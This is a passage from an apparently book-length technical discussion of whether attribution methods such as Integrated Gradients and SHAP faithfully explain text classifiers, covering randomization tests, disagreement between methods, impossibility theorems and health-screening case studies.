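For IG, an overlap of 56% means that the two trained models shared roughly 72% of their highlighted tokens. The trained and untrained models shared about 67%, so replacing a trained head with a random one changed the highlights only slightly more than training the head again did. In three combinations, all with RoBERTa, the untrained model matched the first trained model better than the second trained model did. The most extreme of these, on full film reviews, is probably an accident, because that untrained model seems to have given every review the same answer. Without it, the average overlap is 58% between the two trained models and 48% between the trained and untrained models.

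In one example of low overlap, two trained models both rated a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their top tokens under plain gradients had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The top tokens for one model included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and those for the other included "heart", "suspense" and pieces of "deftly".

The small gap between 56% and 50% is weaker evidence against IG than it looks. The encoder does much of the computation in these classifiers, and the untrained model still had it. If the encoder passes on a lot of information about some tokens and little about others, the same tokens may matter to any head, and a faithful method should highlight them in both models. Zafar and colleagues also scored tokens by the norm, which ignores sign, so a word that counted towards "positive" in one model and against it in the other would have been treated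 as agreement, even though signs changed most in the image tests.

They chose the norm because the sum did badly in a removal test. With BERT on single sentences, they had to remove 38% of the tokens to change the model's answer when they ranked tokens by the norm, 61% when they removed tokens at random, and 71% when they ranked tokens by the sum. The sum did worse than random removal in 13 of the 16 combinations. A developer working with these classifiers would have had to choose between the sum, which kept the signs of the scores but failed the removal test, and the norm, which passed the test but gave scores that barely differed between a trained head and a random one.

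*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) is more reassuring. It reports that starting BERT's fine-tuning from different random weights had only a limited effect on the scores, though the effect was larger for long sentences than for short ones. The effect of length is uncertain, because Zafar and colleagues found a higher average overlap for IG on full reviews (63%) than on single sentences (53%).

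Highlighting whole sentences instead of tokens may make explanations more stable. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, giving each sentence one score. For IG, sentence scores usually agreed better between two trained models than token scores did. But sentence scores were less useful for distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one, so the extra stability did not come from a closer match to what the model had learned.

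### Removal scores need a control

The untrained models also show that an attribution method can do well in a removal test even when the model's answers are mostly useless. Zafar and colleagues replaced tokens with the unknown-word symbol, either from the highest attribution score down or in random order, until the model's answer changed. On the trained models, this took 43.6% of the tokens on average with IG and 62.3% in random order. On the untrained models, it took 39.4% with IG and 46.8% in random order. IG beat random order for 13 of the 16 untrained models. On the biographies, the untrained models picked the right profession 1% to 3% of the time.

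A model with a random head still responds to some tokens more than others, and IG found some of those tokens, so this result is not an error in IG. However, a vendor therefore cannot use a better-than-random removal score to show that the highlights reflect what the model learned about illness or hiring. The vendor would also have to run the same test on an untrained copy. In these experiments, IG's lead over random order was 18.7 points on trained models and 7.4 on untrained ones, so a good part of the lead did not depend on training the head.

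Sparse autoencoders, a newer method for studying language models, have the same problem. They break a model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words, and researchers score how well each description predicts when its feature is active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from models with random weights can also score highly, although they did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start.

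### Whether two models owe a person the same reason

The axiom of implementation invariance applies only to two models that give the same output for every input. The pairs of trained models that Zafar and colleagues compared did not meet this condition, so different highlights for a pair do not violate the axiom. The two models in each pair agreed on the category for most test texts, but their probabilities may have differed, and so may their answers to altered texts.

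Explanations that differ between training runs may even be correct. Suppose nearly every letter with "Ref. B" at the foot also opens with "Dear Hiring Team". One training run could produce a model that relies on the reference, and another a model that relies on the greeting, though both would reject the same letters. Faithful explanations of the two models would have to differ, so if both displays coloured the same words, at least one would be wrong. Zafar and colleagues suggest that repetition in texts may be one cause of the low overlap between explanations.

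Models that differ only in their random start can behave differently. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) describes toxic-comment classifiers whose balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while a measure of unequal error rates between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tabular data and on images. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data or which units were randomly switched off during training, then compared attributions, including IG, wherever two networks gave the same answer. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement between attributions. They treat low agreement as evidence, but not proof, that the networks used different features.

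A developer could look for better evidence by making two copies of the text, one without the words highlighted for model A and one without those highlighted for model B, and running both models on each copy. If each model's output changes more when its own highlighted words are missing, the two models rely on different words. If it makes no difference which set is missing, the attributions may be wrong, or the text may be so repetitive that many different sets of words could support the same output.

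IG gives the same scores every time for a fixed model, text, baseline and number of steps, so any change in the highlights after retraining comes from the model. SHAP usually relies on random samples of word or feature combinations, so its scores can change even when the model does not. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured both kinds of variation. On two small datasets, about credit and diabetes, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP on the same model did. On two larger datasets, about income and credit, rerunning SHAP changed them more. A lender using SHAP could therefore give an applicant two different explanations of the same refusal without changing the model.

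Requiring models trained from different random seeds to give identical reasons is therefore an unfair test of faithfulness, but it is more reasonable as a demand on the employer. If the words in an applicant's explanation depend on the random seed, they describe only one version of the model, and she learns little from them about what the employer looks for. To give her more, the employer could train several versions and report only the words that most of them relied on, though this would no longer explain the particular model that rejected her.

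### When methods disagree about the same model

Explanations can also conflict without any retraining. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

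Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on a model that sorts news by topic, using the 11 highest-scored words in each text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were the same and in the same position. This measure is strict, since moving the first word to last place shifts all the others and reduces agreement to zero. Ignoring order, plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. On data about criminal defendants, IG agreed closely with gradient times input, much as it had in the tests with planted words, but disagreed strongly with plain gradients.

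Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared complete rankings of the tokens, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of tokens in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. These are the average values for IG against four other methods, on DistilBERT (the smaller version of BERT) and on an LSTM:

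| IG compared with | DistilBERT, full reviews | DistilBERT, single sentences | LSTM, full reviews | LSTM, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Deep-SHAP | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.11 means two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The methods agreed much more closely on the LSTM. Grad-SHAP is based on IG, so its higher agreement with IG is not independent confirmation.

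Some of this disagreement must be error. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate the Shapley value, but on DistilBERT the correlation between them was only 0.11 for full reviews and 0.04 for single sentences, so at least one of them must have been a poor approximation. Likewise, if two runs of IG with different numbers of steps disagree, at least one must be inaccurate, because both estimate the same integral.

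Two methods that measure different things can disagree and both be right. In the toy model where either warning word is enough, the plain gradient correctly shows that a tiny change would have no effect, and IG correctly divides up the rise from the baseline. Two correct attributions can even have opposite signs. Suppose a lender's model gives a refusal logit of 0 to an applicant with no bankruptcies, 2 with one, 3 with two and 2 with three, and the logit changes smoothly in between. For an applicant with three, the gradient is negative because the logit is falling there, while IG with a baseline of no bankruptcies gives +2. Her bankruptcies count against her when she is compared with someone who has none, but in her favour when she is compared with someone who has slightly fewer. A display that shows a single colour should be labelled with the comparison used.

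Kendall's τ can also show more disagreement than a reader would see. Neely and colleagues give an example of a review sentence where most methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average τ was 0.01, because τ weights the order of unimportant words as heavily as the order of important ones. They doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, and recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. For screening, this is poor advice on its own, because it selects explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

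Choosing the answer that most methods agree on is not safe either, because related methods can share the same fault and developers can deliberately produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree, with the developer controlling how much. Such a model might be easier to explain, but users could no longer treat the agreement as independent evidence.

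People seem to settle conflicts between explanations by habit. When Krishna and colleagues gave data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, in two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it. A vendor with six methods available can choose whichever one makes the product look most sensible. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that a developer can even make a model's gradients misleading while its predictions stay almost the same, so an attribution supplied by an interested party needs independent checking.

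## What the theorems rule out

A developer whose attributions do badly on these tests might look for a better baseline or a different method. Some failures would remain, because models that behave in opposite ways can have identical attribution scores.

The toy models with the warning words "overdose" (x1) and "goodbye" (x2) are an example. Either word is enough in min(1, x1 + x2), and both are necessary in x1 × x2. In the second model, the gradient for each word along the straight path equals α, the fraction of the distance covered, and averages 0.5. Integrated Gradients (IG) therefore gives each word 0.5 in both models:

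| | Either word: min(1, x1 + x2) | Both words: x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| IG scores | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output after lowering x1 from 1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Output without "overdose" | 1 | 0 |

The scores therefore cannot tell a counsellor whether the model would still have flagged the message without "overdose".

### No better than guessing

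Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2024. They imagine a user with a yes/no question about how a model's output responds to a feature. She sees the attribution scores and answers by any rule she likes, including one that involves chance. Two numbers measure how good her rule is:

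sensitivity = the lowest probability that she answers yes, over all models for which yes is correct

specificity = the lowest probability that she answers no, over all models for which no is correct

A user who ignores the scores and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Anyone who guesses gets a total of 1. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every rule:

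sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

IG and SHAP are both complete and linear, so no way of reading their scores can beat guessing in the worst case.

The two models in the table prove this for IG and the counsellor's question. Suppose she asks whether removing "overdose" would lower the output. Her rule works from scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, so it returns yes with the same probability, p, for each. Yes is correct for the both-words model, so her sensitivity is at most p. No is correct for the either-word model, so her specificity is at most 1 − p, and the two add up to at most 1.

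The general theorem covers every complete and linear method and makes two assumptions. The first is that the question concerns changes within some neighbourhood of the input, while the baseline lies at least partly outside it. The second is that the model class includes models that combine either kind of behaviour near the input with many kinds further away, which is easily true of neural networks.

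The proof fixes how a model behaves near the input and then alters the model elsewhere until the scores come out as required. A simple family of models shows how this works. Let the output be h(x1) + h(x2), where:

h(x) = 0.5x + c·x(1 − x)

The second term is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so h rises from 0 to 0.5 whatever the value of c. IG and SHAP, with a baseline of zero, therefore give each word 0.5 in every model of this family. But the slope of h at x = 1 is 0.5 − c, which can be anything:

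| c | Score for each word | Slope at the input | Effect of slightly lowering x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Output falls |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Almost none |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | Output rises |

The score depends only on the total rise in the model's output between baseline and input, so it can be the same whether the output is still rising at the input or has passed its peak. The red on "three months" in the applicant's letter therefore does not show whether "four months" would have helped or hurt her.

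In this family, the score correctly predicts that setting a word all the way back to its baseline value lowers the output by 0.5, because the model adds up a separate function for each word. When words interact, as in the either-word and both-words models, the score can mispredict the effect of a full reset too.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. It is the slope at the input, so it gives the right direction for a small enough change to the input of a smooth model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can succeed on questions about such changes where IG fails. In the first table, it would be 0 for the either-word model and 1 for the both-words model. But replacing "three" with "four" is not a small change, so the gradient may give the wrong direction for it.

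### Results on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on tables and images. One task was recourse, which means working out whether changing a feature would move the output in the direction the person wants. The other was identifying spurious features by working out whether the output responded to a given feature. IG and SHAP performed close to chance.

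These networks came from ordinary training, so the failure does not require a contrived model. However, none of the data was text. A writer can only replace one word with another, not adjust it by a small amount as one could a pixel or an income.

On text, IG did very well in some tests with planted tokens and barely beat random choice in some removal tests. But a planted token can decide the label by itself, which a single word rarely does in a real covering letter or crisis chat.

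### Whether real models are regular enough

A defender of IG can reply that the theorem is about the worst case, so a rule for reading scores might fail on one unusual network and still work on every classifier a clinic could buy.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this with an average-case result, which shows that the difficulty is not confined to a single bad model. The h(x) family shows why averaging over models need not help. If half the models with the same scores rise at the input and half fall, any rule based on those scores will be right half the time. But training may produce one kind far more often than the other. An average over models is informative about fine-tuned text classifiers only if it weights models roughly as training does, and nobody knows those weights.

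The defender can also argue that trained models are smoother than the theorem allows for. How much this would help depends on how quickly the slope can change. For a feature that moves from 0 to 1, the IG score is the average slope along the path. If the slope changes at a rate of at most β along the path, the slope at the input can differ from that average by at most β/2. If the score is 0.5 and β = 0.4, the slope at the input lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so lowering the feature slightly must lower the output. If β = 4, the slope could lie anywhere between −1.5 and 2.5, so the score does not show whether lowering the feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

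*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how simple a model must be before an explanation adds to what a user already knows. Suppose an auditor knows what class of models a vendor uses and sees the output for one applicant. Many models in the class would give that output, and the vendor's explanation rules out some of them. Under the paper's definition, the explanation is informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the output is accurate but fails this test.

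By this definition, a gradient gives the auditor no useful information if the model could be any differentiable function. Even knowing that the model is almost a straight line is not enough, because a line with tiny, steep ripples can have almost any slope at a single point, whatever its overall trend. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on how steep the model can be and on how quickly its slope can change. Similarly, SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but can be informative for shallow ones.

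The proofs are for tabular data and do not cover IG. Günther and colleagues note that IG might behave differently because it uses gradients along a path, which covers a larger region than a single point. Still, their results support requiring a vendor that relies on its model's smoothness to measure and disclose it. The paper also suggests that the vendor could instead guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant's data. For text, that distance would have to be large enough to include real alternative words, or the guarantee would cover only inputs that nobody can write.

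### Whether attributions answer some other question

IG's inventors defined it as a way to divide up an output, so its failure to predict the effect of a change may not be a flaw. Sarpong and Commey likewise define attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. On this view, attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 are correct for both warning-word models, and anyone who wants to know what would happen without "overdose" needs another method.

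This defence is sound, but it means the display supports only a much weaker claim. An accurate label would be "each word's share of the difference in output between this text and a blank one, calculated along a path of inputs nobody writes". Most clinicians and applicants instead want to know whether the output depended on a phrase, or whether the phrase is a sign of illness or a fair reason for refusal.

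The scores cannot identify signs of illness either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help the model predict it. Suppose patients with dementia pause more, and all patients pause more when the interviewer speaks slowly. A classifier could count the patient's pauses and subtract an amount for the interviewer's slowness. If interviewers speak equally slowly to healthy and ill patients, their slowness is not a sign of dementia, even though the classifier uses it. IG, SHAP and LIME can all give such a variable a nonzero score.

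That score is faithful because the model did use the interviewer's speech. But a clinician who read the highlighted words as symptoms would still be misled, and a developer who mistook them for a shortcut might remove a useful correction.

### Asking the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on inputs that answer that question. They report that this can outperform more complex attribution methods. The counsellor can answer her question with one extra run, on the message without "overdose". The either-word model gives that message 1, and the both-words model gives it 0.

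Broader questions take more runs. An employer may want to know whether changing only the length of the applicant's last job would ever change the classifier's decision. The employer could draw altered letters at random from a list of reasonable alternatives and run the classifier on each. If at least 1% of the alternatives would change the decision, the chance that 300 independent draws all miss them is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none of the 300 changes the decision, the employer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the alternatives would.

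A small classifier that processes 100 letters a second would finish the 300 runs in three seconds. A large generative model would be slower and more expensive. Even so, an employer that rents a model and sees only its outputs could run this test, but it could not run IG.

Direct queries also have limits. A 20-sentence letter has more than a million (2²⁰) possible combinations of sentences to keep or remove, so the employer has to decide which combinations matter. It also has to decide which alterations are reasonable, because the model's output for a garbled letter may not help anyone understand a decision about a normal one. Attribution methods require the same judgment, but the choice of baseline tends to hide it.

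*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers how an outside auditor, or a group of users, could check explanations from a provider they don't trust. The auditor or users collect decisions along with their explanations and look for inconsistencies. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. Rejected applicants who compare their explanations may have too few to expose a false one. An auditor who can choose the inputs and query the decision directly doesn't need the provider's explanation.

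### One ranking for many models

The results so far concern a single trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether one ranking of features can hold for every model that the same training process might produce. They prove that it cannot when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other, and different training runs rank them in opposite orders. They use three familiar words in special senses:

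| Word | Meaning in the theorem |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do. |
| Stable | The ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. |
| Complete | The ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. |

"Complete" here does not mean that the scores add up to a total. "Faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the attribution scores, so a ranking can be faithful in this sense even if the scores misrepresent the model. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe the earlier theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since IG has both.

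The proof is short. Suppose one training run gives "Ref. B" a higher score than "Dear Hiring Team", and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order contradicts one model's scores and so is not faithful. How much the theorem matters depends on how often training runs disagree in this way.

The order of two correlated features often changes between models when their importance is similar, but rarely when one is clearly more important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models, each made of many small decision trees, on measurements of breast tumours. Two features that both measure the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed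 in only 2%. On one set of real loan data, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

The problem is still common in tabular data. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair of features whose order changed in more than 10% of training runs. In a simulation of loan decisions, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have had a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the lender used.

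The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many trained models and allow ties, which gives up completeness. In the simulation, averaging made the main reason stable for every refused applicant. But the average does not explain the model that refused a given applicant. The theorem is no objection to a lender who explains only that model and makes no claim about others, because that lender has not promised stability.

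### Correlated words and repeated evidence

The theorem's logic applies to any set of scores, including those for words in a single text. If two training runs rank two phrases in a chat in opposite orders, no fixed ranking can match both. The evidence that such reversals are common doesn't carry over, because it comes mostly from tabular data and mostly from scores averaged over many people. Caraker and colleagues argue that scores for individual cases should be at least as unstable as the averages, but only if the variation between models is roughly independent of the variation between cases.

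The paper reports two small experiments on text. In the first, DistilBERT was fine-tuned five times on film-review sentences, and tokens were ranked by how much attention they received. About 14.5% of neighbouring pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". In the second, random noise was added to the weights of ten copies of the model, and 88% of pairs were unstable, but the noise was much larger than the differences between real training runs. The paper calls these results preliminary and does not formally extend the theorem to language models. Attention weights are also a different measure from IG scores.

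The second experiment used 50 tree-based models trained on word frequencies in newsgroup posts. The highest-scored word was unstable in 60% of the posts, yet only two pairs of words were unstable when scores were averaged over all posts. Most words were only weakly correlated, so collinearity between pairs of words seems unlikely to explain most of the instability in individual posts. Some of it may have come from words with nearly equal scores.

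Redundancy in a text is also different from collinearity. "Overdose" and "goodbye" are redundant in a chat if either word alone would be enough to produce the same output, but they are collinear only if they tend to appear in the same chats throughout the training data. If many training chats contain just one of them, every accurate model has to learn how to respond to each word alone, so models from different training runs can differ less in how they respond to the two words.

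By contrast, if "Ref. B" and "Dear Hiring Team" nearly always appear together, the training letters contain little evidence about either one alone. A developer who finds such a pair could colour both phrases alike and label them interchangeable. That label would fairly summarise the training data, but it would be false for a model that responds only to "Ref. B".

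## What happened when attributions were tested in health screening

Few researchers have run these tests on models meant for health care. In the study closest to real screening, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared three dementia classifiers and found that the most accurate one had the least faithful highlights.

### A dementia classifier that failed the test

Clinicians use the "Cookie Theft" picture to prompt speech. It shows a boy on a stool reaching for a cookie jar while a woman dries dishes beside an overflowing sink. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained their models on 108 transcripts of people describing this picture and 105 transcripts of conversational interviews from another collection. They tested the models on 48 other descriptions of the picture, 24 by people with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia and 24 by healthy people.

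All three models were versions of BERT:

- **Plain classifier:** reads only the transcript and predicts the diagnosis from a token that summarises the whole text.
- **Prompt-based model:** the one described earlier, which fills in the blank after "Patient has diagnosis".
- **Classifier with prompt:** reads the same wording, but predicts from the summary token. It shows what the wording does on its own.

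Over five training runs with different random seeds, the prompt-based model had an average accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the other two models, a difference of one transcript in 48. The plain classifier was slightly better at ranking ill speakers above healthy ones.

The prompt-based model had learned something about the diagnosis. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model uses to represent the blank, and it recovered the diagnosis with an F1 score of 0.80. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.) When they shuffled the diagnoses as a check, the score fell to 0.47. It was still unclear whether Integrated Gradients (IG) could trace that information back to particular words.

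To find out, they ran deletion and insertion tests, masking or restoring the words that IG scored highest for the probability of dementia. The table gives the average fall in that probability after masking and the average rise after restoring, so positive numbers are good in every column:

| Model | Masking 5% | Masking 20% | Masking 50% | Restoring 5% | Restoring 20% | Restoring 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
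| Prompt-based model | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Plain classifier | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Classifier with prompt | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

Restoring the words that supposedly pointed to dementia raised the dementia probability for both classifiers, as expected, but lowered it for the prompt-based model. Masking the words that were supposed to be the main evidence had little effect on any of the models.

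The spread between seeds is large compared with these effects. By a rough calculation, the prompt-based model's fall after restoring words is distinguishable from zero only at 50%, while the plain classifier's rise is distinguishable at all three levels. No positive masking result is distinguishable from zero. Every seed used the same 48 transcripts, so the spread does not measure how much the results would change with other speakers.

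Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde report no results for random words, so we can't tell how much of the plain classifier's 0.122 depends on which words they restored. Their list of settings gives neither the baseline nor the number of steps for IG. The starting point of the insertion test is also unclear. Their appendix describes a text with only the selected words masked, but restoring those words would recreate the original text and make the insertion and deletion results identical.

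Masking may also make a transcript look more like impaired speech, because people with dementia often leave words out. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the 50% of words with the largest scores, positive or negative, the dementia probability rose by 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model. They explain the rise by noting that many of those words counted against dementia, but the gaps themselves could have added to it. They treat all results at 50% masking as a stress test because texts with that many words masked are out-of-distribution.

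### The words it highlighted

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde averaged the prompt-based model's scores for each word across transcripts and seeds. The words that counted most towards dementia were "reach", "out", "something", "anything" and "cookies". Those that counted most against it were "okay", "lid", "guess", "cabinets" and "curtains". The filler "uh" and the transcription mark "XX" also counted against it.

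A clinician could make sense of part of this list. People with dementia tend to use vague words, such as "something", and a healthy speaker might mention more details, such as the curtains. But the attribution for "uh" contradicts earlier research, which links fillers to cognitive impairment, and "reach" and "cookies" just describe what the picture shows. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that the scores mostly reflect the picture's vocabulary, conversational words and transcription marks, and they warn against treating them as clinical evidence. The whole list, including the parts that seem to make sense, comes from the model that failed the insertion test.

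The scores also varied a lot between seeds. "Cookies" had a mean score of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so it may well have counted towards dementia after one training run and against it after another.

As a check, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde applied SHAP to one of the five trained versions of the prompt-based model. It highlighted the same kinds of words, but of the 20 words at the top and bottom of the IG list, only 11 had the same sign under SHAP, when about 10 would match by chance. Under SHAP, "cookies", "reaching" and "drying" counted against dementia, although "reach" and "dry" counted towards it. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing one training run with an average of five.

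The most accurate model did worst, and the prompt's wording alone does not explain why, since the classifier with the prompt behaved like the plain one. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect the step in which the model fills the blank. That prediction combines the transcript, the fixed wording and the possible diagnosis words, and the combined effect may not be attributable to any single word. They have not tested this explanation, and they caution that they studied one prompt and one pair of small datasets. The result is therefore a warning about this kind of model, not an estimate of how often attributions fail in dementia screening.

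### Medical coding and medical literature

Larger studies in other areas of medicine had more mixed results. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) is about medical coding, which means assigning standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a patient's records. A model suggests codes, and a human coder has to find the evidence for each one in a document that may be thousands of words long. According to Edin and colleagues, nobody had previously tested whether the explanations in this field were faithful.

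The researchers trained a coding model in five ways, ten times each. One was ordinary training. Another also taught the model to focus its attention on passages that people had marked as evidence. The other three were forms of adversarial training intended to make the model ignore irrelevant words. One penalised large gradients, one added small noise to the embeddings, chosen to be as harmful as possible, and one masked about 90% of the input.

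They also introduced an attribution method, AttInGrad, which multiplies two existing scores:

AttInGrad = attention weight × norm of (embedding × gradient)

A word scores highly only if both methods rate it highly. The idea came from noticing that attention and gradients often failed on different words. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for agreement between each method's highlights and the marked evidence in 61 hospital discharge summaries:

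| Method | Ordinary training | Trained on marked evidence | Gradient penalty | Added noise | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 |

Adversarial training improved integrated gradients by at most 1.5 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Adding noise made all three methods slightly worse. Edin and colleagues say they cannot conclude that the small gains came from the model relying on fewer irrelevant words. They also doubt earlier reports that adversarial training makes text explanations more faithful, because those studies used a removal score that is unsuitable for comparing models.

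The scores in the table measure plausibility. Edin and colleagues measured faithfulness using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. AttInGrad beat attention on both metrics. It also beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but was slightly worse on sufficiency.

Two explanations can be equally plausible to people but differ in how faithful they are to the model. Attention in the model trained on marked evidence scored 42.2 for agreement with people, and AttInGrad in the model trained with masking scored 41.9. Hospital coders asked to choose between them would have found them about equally convincing. But attention's sufficiency score was twice as high, and a higher score means a less faithful explanation. Edin and colleagues suspect that training on the marked passages mainly improved the attention scores without changing what the model relied on, since it barely improved the gradient-based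 explanations.

IG did better in a study of medical literature. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, explained a classifier that judges whether published studies used rigorous methods, so the results are about papers rather than patients. They chose 200 papers spread evenly over the range of the classifier's probabilities, which gave them many difficult cases.

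The researchers masked the words that counted towards "rigorous" one after another and averaged the fall in its probability. They did the reverse for words that counted against it, then combined the two results. IG scored 0.225 and SHAP 0.222, well within the margin of error of each other. The researchers also had GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, choose words to mask, examine the classifier's outputs and score every word. It scored 0.025 when it could not see the words and 0.029 when it could, at a cost of about a dollar per study. This test used one older model and one set of instructions, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do.

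IG and SHAP got almost the same removal score but ranked the words quite differently. Their Kendall's τ was 0.19, so they put only about 60% of word pairs in the same order. Two methods with similar removal scores can therefore show readers different reasons for the same decision.

Zhou and colleagues consider both methods suitable for use alongside a good classifier, but their evidence shows only that both are much better than GPT-4o at finding words that affect this classifier. They give no score for random rankings in the main text. They also acknowledge a problem with the baseline, a text made up entirely of padding symbols. The classifier gave it an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, whereas 41.5% of the sampled studies were rigorous. This bias towards "not rigorous" may have inflated the scores of words that counted towards "rigorous".

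The task and the amount of training data probably helped too. Words such as "randomized" and "blind" nearly state the criteria for a rigorous study, whereas no single word in a description of a kitchen reveals a dementia diagnosis. The classifier also learned from more than 42,000 examples, while the dementia models had 213.

### How screening papers support their highlights

Many papers on health screening present attributions without such a test. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde note that most earlier work on explaining dementia models looked at whether the explanations were clinically plausible or useful. Four papers on other conditions show what researchers offer instead of a test, but they are too few to show how common each practice is.

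For suicide risk, Nguyen and colleagues went beyond colouring posts by averaging each word's IG scores over all their training posts. They then used the averages to classify new posts without running the language model. Good results would suggest that the scores had captured something useful about risk. The best version had an F1 of only 17% when sorting posts into four levels of risk, but 87% on the easier task of detecting whether there was any risk at all.

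The second figure may be only slightly better than the result of giving every post the same label. The version that used the median score had a recall of 89.58% and an F1 of 84.65%. A program that answered "some risk" for every post would get the same figures if 89.58% of the posts carried some risk and recall and F1 were weighted by group size. The best version improved on that by about two points. Predicting the correct label also doesn't test faithfulness, because the scores could match the labels without reflecting how the original model reached its outputs.

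In *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder*, Bucur, Cosma and colleagues (2022) built a model that reads 16 or 32 posts by one person at a time. They used integrated gradients (IG) to rank whole posts. In the examples they gave to support the rankings, the top posts described symptoms and the bottom ones were mostly about other things.

They also ran something close to an insertion test, though they did not intend it as one. In one entry to a competition, they gave the model each person's most recent posts. In another, they gave it the posts that IG had ranked highest:

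| Condition | Posts given to the model | Share of flagged people who had the condition | Share of people with the condition who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling disorder | Most recent | 26% | 98% |
| Gambling disorder | Chosen by IG | 12% | 99% |
| Depression | Most recent | 40% | 90% |
| Depression | Chosen by IG | 21% | 94% |

Compared with using the most recent posts, choosing posts by IG caught slightly more of the people with each condition but roughly halved the precision. This is consistent with IG finding posts that raise the model's output, since it would find such posts for healthy people too. A random selection of posts would have been a better comparison. Highlights chosen this way could also mislead reviewers, because the 16 most worrying posts in a history of several hundred may look alarming for almost anybody.

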